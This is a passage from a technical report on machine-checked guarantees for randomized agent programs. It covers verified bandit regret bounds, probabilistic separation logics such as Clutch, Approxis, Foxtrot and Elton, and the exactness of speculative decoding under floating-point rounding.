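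- The regret proof could allow every operation a stated error, and a separate proof could show that floating-point operations stay within it. This would give a guarantee about the program that runs, at the cost of longer proofs.

The third proposal is harder to carry out for UCB than for Thompson sampling. If two scores are almost equal, a tiny rounding error can change UCB's action with probability 1, so the bound for sampler error doesn't help. In Thompson sampling, the same rounding error changes the action only if the two random draws are close. This usually has a small probability that the proof can bound, as in the Beta example.

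A machine-checked regret theorem may also depend on facts that haven't been machine-checked. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) includes a Lean proof of a regret bound for OFUL, a UCB-style algorithm for linear bandits. The full development has 57 theorems and no unfinished proofs, but it assumes as axioms 12 facts about matrices, described as standard results that Lean's mathematical library doesn't yet contain. If one of these axioms were stated wrongly, for instance without a condition it needs, Lean could accept a false theorem.

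### Allowing for deployment error

*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret of language-model agents that keep their parameters fixed and store reusable policies based on feedback. The ideal algorithm draws a policy from a growing collection, using sampling weights that fall exponentially with estimated losses, and receives only the loss of the policy it runs. To account for differences between this algorithm and the real agent, the agent's regret bound adds several terms to the ideal one, including a term for deployment error. Lean checks all thirteen numbered results, but applying them to a particular agent still requires showing that it meets their assumptions.

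For the average regret to vanish, the deployment term divided by T must tend to 0. If sampling is inexact and one wrong choice can have lasting effects, the general upper bound on the deployment term is dT²/2. A fixed d is then too large, so the designer needs a d that shrinks faster than 1/T.

The algorithm of Li and colleagues is also sensitive to ratio errors. To estimate losses without bias from partial feedback, it divides each observed loss by the probability p of drawing that policy. If the code draws the policy with probability q instead, the average estimate is wrong by a factor of q/p. A ratio bound limits this factor, but a small total variation distance doesn't when p is small.

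### Whether a verified Thompson sampler exists

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a fully verified Thompson sampler, and none of the projects above includes a quantilizer. For rewards of 0 and 1, most of the sampling part already exists. The (S + 1)th smallest of S + F + 1 independent uniform numbers has a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, which is why Thompson's box worked. Liu and colleagues verified exact uniform draws and comparisons between them, and their proof about the larger of two uniform draws covers Beta(2, 1). A sampler built this way would draw about 50 million uniform numbers over 10,000 rounds, which is slow but feasible.

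The remaining work is to prove the general Beta case, formalize a regret theorem for Thompson sampling, and connect both to a program that updates the counts correctly. The existing work is also split between two proof assistants, with Zar and the multiplicative-weights learner in Coq and the bandit library in Lean. A best-of-N quantilizer should be easier to verify because its cap on each action doesn't depend on a posterior or a regret theorem. The cap requires only a proof that the program draws at most N actions from the base distribution and takes one of them.

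## 2022–2026: logics for programs with state, interaction and adversaries

Unlike the four-worlds program, a working agent's code stores its posterior in memory allocated at run time, passes functions to other components, and runs alongside other threads. The versions of pGCL and pRHL in the earlier sections assume a fixed list of variables and a single thread, so anyone using them would have to simplify such code before proving anything about it. Since 2023, a group of researchers centred on Aarhus University has built a series of logics that handle these features directly.

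All of these logics extend separation logic, which tracks the part of memory that each piece of code may use. The assertion ℓ ↦ v means that location ℓ holds the value v and that the code that has the assertion owns ℓ, so no other code can change it. The assertion P \* Q means that P and Q hold for separate parts of memory. If some code needs only the part that P describes, any fact Q about the rest still holds after the code runs. A proof about an agent's planner can therefore ignore the memory of every other component. Iris, a framework for building separation logics in Coq (since renamed Rocq), extends ownership to "ghost" resources that exist only in the proof. It also supports invariants, which are facts about shared memory that every step of every component must preserve.

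### Contextual refinement

A sampler is usually one component of a larger program, and its designer wants to know whether the larger program could tell it from the ideal sampler. Let C[e] be a program C with the component e in it. Then e₁ contextually refines e₂ if, for every well-typed C,

```
Pr(C[e₁] terminates)  ≤  Pr(C[e₂] terminates)
```

If each refines the other, they are contextually equivalent, which means no surrounding program can distinguish them. Comparing termination probabilities is enough because C can convert other observations into termination. For example, if C stops when the component returns action 1 and loops forever otherwise, the probability that C terminates is the probability that the component returns action 1.

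This inequality is the reverse of McIver and Morgan's, under which a refinement keeps or raises every guarantee. Here, a component that never returns refines every other component of its type. A proof that the four-worlds program contextually refines the ideal coin therefore shows only that the program takes action 1 with probability at most 2/3 and action 2 with probability at most 1/3. To get exact probabilities, the designer must also prove either that the program terminates with probability 1 or that the coin refines the program.

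C must be well-typed, which means it can call the functions that a component provides but can't read the component's private memory. The definition doesn't cover an attacker who can read that memory, or one who can time the component with an outside clock.

### Clutch: coupling draws made at different times

*Asynchronous Probabilistic Couplings in Higher-Order Separation Logic* (Gregersen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2023) introduced Clutch, the first logic in the series. Its judgement e₁ ≾ e₂ : τ means that e₁ refines e₂ at type τ. A soundness theorem states that every derivable judgement implies contextual refinement.

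Clutch solves a problem with the timing of random draws. A Thompson sampler that keeps one sampled world for a whole episode could take either of these forms:

```
eager:   w := uniform {0, 1, 2}
         return a function that gives the best action for w

lazy:    r := empty
         return a function that
             sets r := uniform {0, 1, 2} if r is empty
             then gives the best action for r
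```

Gregersen and colleagues use the same pair of programs with a coin flip in place of the world. The eager version flips the coin before it returns, while the lazy version waits until its function is called, so pRHL's basic coupling rule can't pair the two flips. CertiCrypt and EasyCrypt have rules for moving a random draw past other code, but these rely on a simple language with global variables and are much harder to justify once programs can store functions and allocate memory.

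Clutch's solution is the presampling tape, a list of future results for a draw. A draw with an empty tape works as usual, and a draw with results on its tape takes the first one. Programs have no command for writing to a tape. Only the proof can do that, by a new rule: when one program draws a value, the proof may add a matching value to a tape in the other program. Any one-to-one matching between the possible values will do. The proof that the lazy version refines the eager one goes as follows:

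1. Attach an empty tape to the lazy version's draw.
2. When the eager version draws w, add the same w to the tape.
3. Maintain an invariant: either r is empty and w is on the tape, or r holds w.
4. Check that each call of the lazy function preserves the invariant and returns the best action for w.

A symmetric argument proves the other direction. Tapes don't appear in the final theorem, because a program with empty tapes behaves like one without them. *Almost-Sure Termination by Guarded Refinement* (2024), which uses tapes to prove termination with probability 1, explains that the method depends on an erasure theorem, which guarantees that presampling doesn't affect how the program runs.

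Because the two versions are equivalent, an agent can draw early without harm if it keeps the draw private. Drawing early broke refinement in pGCL because an opponent's demonic choice could depend on the stored world. A well-typed opponent in Clutch can't read w, so it gains nothing from the early draw. Gregersen and colleagues checked the language, the logic, its soundness and all their examples in Coq.

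### Approxis: error as a resource

Haselwarter, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs*, added an error budget to Clutch. In their logic, Approxis, the judgement

```
rwp e₁ ≾ e₂ {Φ}
```

means, roughly, that if e₁ terminates with a value v₁, then e₂ terminates with a value v₂ such that Φ(v₁, v₂) holds. A proof can start with an error credit of ε, which is permission to be wrong with probability up to ε. Suppose one program draws from N + 1 equally likely values and the other from the same values plus one more. By spending a credit of 1/(N + 2), the proof can treat the two draws as equal, because that is the probability that the second program draws the extra value. If the proofs in both directions need a credit of at most ε, the two output distributions are within ε of each other.

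Approxis treats the error as a resource, like a memory location, rather than as a number attached to the judgement, as in apRHL. A proof can therefore split the error and save it for the part of the program that needs it. The idea comes from Eris, a logic for single programs. A proof in Eris can also give more error credit to some results of a draw than to others, as long as the average doesn't exceed the original amount.

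This accounting gives a bound of 1/768, the true total variation distance, for the four-worlds program that stops after four passes and takes action 1 by default. The proof starts with a credit of 1/768. A successful pass needs no credit, so a failed pass, which has probability 1/4, can receive four times the current amount. After four failures the credit has grown to 256/768, or 1/3, which is just enough to rule out world 2, the one ideal world in which the default action would be wrong.

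The same growth can be used to prove that two programs are exactly equal. For the original program with no limit on passes, the proof matches the sampled world with the ideal one when a pass succeeds, and leaves the ideal draw for later when a pass fails. Haselwarter and colleagues call this a fragmented coupling. The proof can start with any positive credit ε. If ε is one in a million, ten failures in a row multiply it by more than a million and bring it above 1. A credit of 1 is enough to prove any claim, because no probability exceeds 1. The two distributions are therefore within ε of each other for every positive ε, so they are equal. The pRHL proof for the same loop needed two intermediate programs and a separate termination argument.

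The main case study is the switching lemma, a cryptographic result for which several published proofs contained mistakes. A client may query a function on N values up to Q times. The function is either completely random or a random permutation, which never returns the same output for two different inputs. The lemma states that the client's probability of answering "permutation" differs between the two cases by at most Q(Q − 1)/(2N). After i queries, a random function repeats an earlier output on a new input with probability at most i/N, so the proof uses that much credit. The eRHL example of drawing with and without replacement has the same bound, but here the client can be any program that makes at most Q queries, including one that chooses each query after seeing the previous outputs.

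The lemma applies to agents that get their random bits by running a 128-bit block cipher on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The cipher never produces the same block twice, as fair bits occasionally would, but this difference changes the probability of any event by at most 2^−49 even after 2^40 blocks, if the cipher behaves like a random permutation. Haselwarter and colleagues checked the lemma in Coq, along with the security of an encryption scheme and several rejection samplers.

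### Foxtrot: randomness and threads together

When a program has several threads, a scheduler decides which one runs next. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) presents Foxtrot as the first logic for contextual refinement of programs with both threads and random draws. Its judgement has the same form as Clutch's. The probability that C[e] terminates depends on the scheduler, so the definition of refinement compares the highest probability any scheduler can achieve for the code with the highest for the specification. A proof must therefore turn every scheduler for the code into a suitable scheduler for the specification.

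One of Foxtrot's new rules couples draws in separate threads with a single draw. Suppose the four-worlds agent draws its two bits in parallel, while the specification draws a number from 0 to 3. The proof attaches a tape to each thread's draw. When the specification draws its number, the proof writes one of the number's two binary digits onto each tape, and the threads read them later in whatever order they run.

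Unlike Clutch, Foxtrot allows presampling only on the code's side. Li and colleagues prove that presampling on the specification's side would be unsound, because the scheduler that the proof constructs could then depend on draws that haven't happened yet. Moving a draw ahead of a demonic choice is invalid in pGCL for the same reason.

Li and colleagues prove that a thread that reads a shared bit, draws a fair bit and returns the exclusive-or of the two is equivalent to a fair coin, even if another thread may change the shared bit at any time. The order matters, because if the first thread drew its fair bit before reading the shared one, a scheduler could let the change happen or not according to the fair bit, and so fix the result. They also prove, as a contextual equivalence, an earlier result of Zilberstein and colleagues that von Neumann's method for getting fair flips from a biased coin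 still works if another thread can change the bias between pairs of flips. The bias must stay the same within a pair, because if it were 0.9 for the first flip and 0.1 for the second, the method would return heads with probability 81/82.

The most practical case study is `randombytes_uniform`, a function in the widely available cryptography library Sodium. To choose a number below N, it draws a 32-bit number and redraws as long as the number is less than 2^32 mod N. It then returns the accepted number mod N. For N = 3, the only rejected number is 0, and the other 2^32 − 1 numbers divide evenly among the three results. An agent that samples one of three worlds this way avoids the small bias of taking any 32-bit number mod 3, and almost always needs only one draw.

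Li and colleagues proved in Rocq that the function is equivalent to a uniform draw, even when other threads are running. But the proof is for a version written in their own ML-like language, which treats reading the system's random source as an ideal draw. The correctness of the C code, its compiler and the random source is still assumed.

### What Foxtrot's observation guarantees to an agent

Using the highest termination probability gives a safety guarantee. Suppose the environment is a program that stops when a certain harmful event occurs and otherwise runs forever. The highest termination probability is then the probability of harm under the worst scheduler. If the specification keeps this probability below some limit for a given environment, any code that refines the specification does too.

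There is no matching guarantee that the agent will act. If an agent deadlocks when two of its threads run in the wrong order, the highest termination probability still comes from a scheduler that runs them in the right order, so Foxtrot's definition can treat this agent as equivalent to one that never deadlocks. Li and colleagues leave refinement based on guaranteed termination to future work. Without it, a designer needs a separate proof that the agent terminates with probability 1 under every scheduler it might run on. That proof, combined with the upper bounds of 2/3 and 1/3, would make the four-worlds probabilities exact.

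The guarantee is also weak when an agent must keep its draws secret, because a scheduler can use the whole state of the program, including private variables. Suppose an opponent's thread keeps switching its guess between action 1 and action 2. A scheduler can read the agent's hidden draw and pause the opponent on the right guess, so the opponent can win with probability 1 even against the ideal coin. Proving the code equivalent to the coin therefore gives no useful guarantee about this game. A sampler whose running time depends on its action might also pass as equivalent to the coin, since a scheduler could already create that dependence in the specification. Li and colleagues suggest restricting schedulers, for example to ones that use only their own internal state.

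### Elton: opponents who can't see the draw

Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Elton*, deal with secret draws in programs without threads. The opponent is an unknown function that the program calls. The logic, also called Elton, bounds the probability that one program gives a bad result. Its judgement

```
{credit(ε)}  e  {v. φ(v)}
```

implies that e returns a value violating φ with probability at most ε, provided that the value is an ordinary one.

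Suppose the four-worlds agent draws its world and an opponent then tries to guess its action. In Eris, the user has to distribute the proof's credit when the agent draws, before knowing which guess to guard against. The user could first prove in Clutch that swapping the draw and the guess makes no difference, but this takes two logics and fails for some larger programs.

Elton postpones the draw in the proof instead. A delayed draw creates an urn, and the program receives a label that stands for a number not yet chosen. The urn resource ι ∼ {0, 1, 2} records that the label ι is equally likely to stand for 0, 1 or 2. The program can store the label and do arithmetic with it. The new rule lets the proof resolve the urn at any later point and distribute its credit among the possible values then.

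For the guessing game, the proof starts with a credit of 2/3. If the opponent guesses action 1, the proof resolves the urn. It gives a credit of 1 to each of worlds 0 and 1, where the guess is right, and nothing to world 2, so the average is 2/3. If the opponent guesses action 2, only world 2 needs a credit of 1, and the average is 1/3. The opponent therefore wins with probability at most 2/3, whatever its code. An adequacy theorem transfers this bound to the original program with ordinary draws.

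Delayed values support arithmetic and comparisons but not branching. A program that reaches an `if` whose test depends on an unresolved label gets stuck, so the proof must resolve the urn first. This would be a problem for an agent that runs a complicated planner on its sampled world before the opponent moves.

In one case study, a program stores a fair bit in a private location and gives an unknown opponent two functions, one that replaces the bit with a fresh flip and one that reverses it. The opponent can call them any number of times, in any order, and make random choices of its own. It can't bias the bit because it can't read the bit before choosing whether to reverse it. If it could read the bit, it would be able to force either result. With the urn resource, one can state "this bit is still fair" as an invariant, which Eris can't express because its assertions describe one state at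 a time.

Li and colleagues also used Elton to bound an attacker's chance of finding an input with a given hash, and of solving the discrete logarithm problem in an idealized model. They checked all the proofs in Rocq. Neither Elton nor Foxtrot covers an opponent that runs in its own thread and must not learn the agent's draws, because Elton has no threads and Foxtrot's schedulers can reveal any secret.

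### Speculative decoding: a coupling that runs

Couplings normally exist only in proofs, but speculative decoding, a widely used algorithm, runs one as part of the program. A language model writes text by repeatedly drawing a token, a short piece of text, from a distribution that depends on the text so far, so it is a policy in this report's sense, with tokens as actions. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them in parallel. *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024) states that the method guarantees output with the same distribution as a sample from the target model.

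Let p(x) be the target's probability for token x and q(x) the draft's. The program draws x from q and accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws a replacement y with probability proportional to max(0, p(y) − q(y)).

Suppose the target is the four-worlds distribution, (2/3, 1/3), and the draft is a fair coin, (1/2, 1/2). The program always accepts token 1, since 2/3 is more than 1/2. It accepts token 2 with probability 2/3, which is 1/3 divided by 1/2. After a rejection, the only possible replacement is token 1. The draft and the output then have this joint distribution:

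| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Draft 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The row totals are the draft distribution and the column totals are the target, so this is a coupling of the two. The program accepts the draft with probability 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. No other coupling can give a higher acceptance probability, because the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/6.

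The general proof is that the program accepts x as a draft with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and produces it as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)), and these add up to p(x). VESSL AI points out in a blog post that the argument doesn't depend on any property of q, so even a very poor draft model affects only the speed.

However, the acceptance test must use the exact q that the draft model samples from. If the draft model proposes token 2 with probability 0.6 but the test uses 0.5, the program outputs token 2 with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 instead of 1/3. This could happen if a programmer adjusted the draft's probabilities before sampling but used the unadjusted ones in the test.

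Coupling whole sequences can save more time. If two consecutive tokens are independent and have the distributions above, checking them separately accepts both with probability 25/36. Coupling the pairs could make them agree with probability up to 29/36. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for checking sequences in *Overcoming Joint Intractability with Lossless Hierarchical Speculative Decoding*, and describe it as provably lossless. They note that checking sequences leads to more accepted tokens than checking one token at a time.

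Other methods give up exactness for speed. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* warns that relaxing the acceptance test "silently rewrites the decoding distribution" and can severely reduce text quality. In the example, a test that accepted every token whose target probability exceeds 0.3 would accept every draft, so the output would follow the draft distribution instead of the target distribution.

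### Exactness on real numbers and on floating-point numbers

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof that speculative decoding preserves the target distribution. The small example would be easy to verify in any of the relational logics above. The draft and the acceptance test together have six equally likely results. Three accept token 1, two accept token 2, and one rejects token 2 and outputs token 1, so four of the six give token 1. A general proof would need the one-line calculation for every finite set of tokens, followed by an induction over the length of the text. Proving only that the accepted tokens match one fixed target text would be simpler, but that proof would contain no probabilities, so it couldn't rule out a biased acceptance test.

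Even the general theorem would be about real numbers, while language models compute with floating-point numbers. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, so the target model can give slightly different probabilities when it checks several tokens in parallel than when it generates them one at a time. At best, speculative decoding then reproduces the probabilities from the parallel check.

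Rounding in the acceptance test can do more damage to rare tokens. Suppose the draft gives a token probability 0.5 and the target gives it 5 × 10^−13, so the program should accept it once in a trillion proposals. If the program draws U from the multiples of 2^−24 between 0 and 1 and accepts when U is below the ratio p(x)/q(x), it accepts whenever U is 0. The token then appears about 60,000 times as often as it should, although the total variation distance is only about 3 × 10^−8. If the test also accepts when U equals the ratio, the program can accept even a token with target probability 0.

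An exact sampler can remove this second error. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, so a program could treat the stored values as exact weights and make each random choice with fair bits, as Zar does. The error in the target would remain, and a designer would have to bound it separately. If each stored probability is within a factor of e^0.001 of the intended one, the probability of a 1,000-token text can still be off by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
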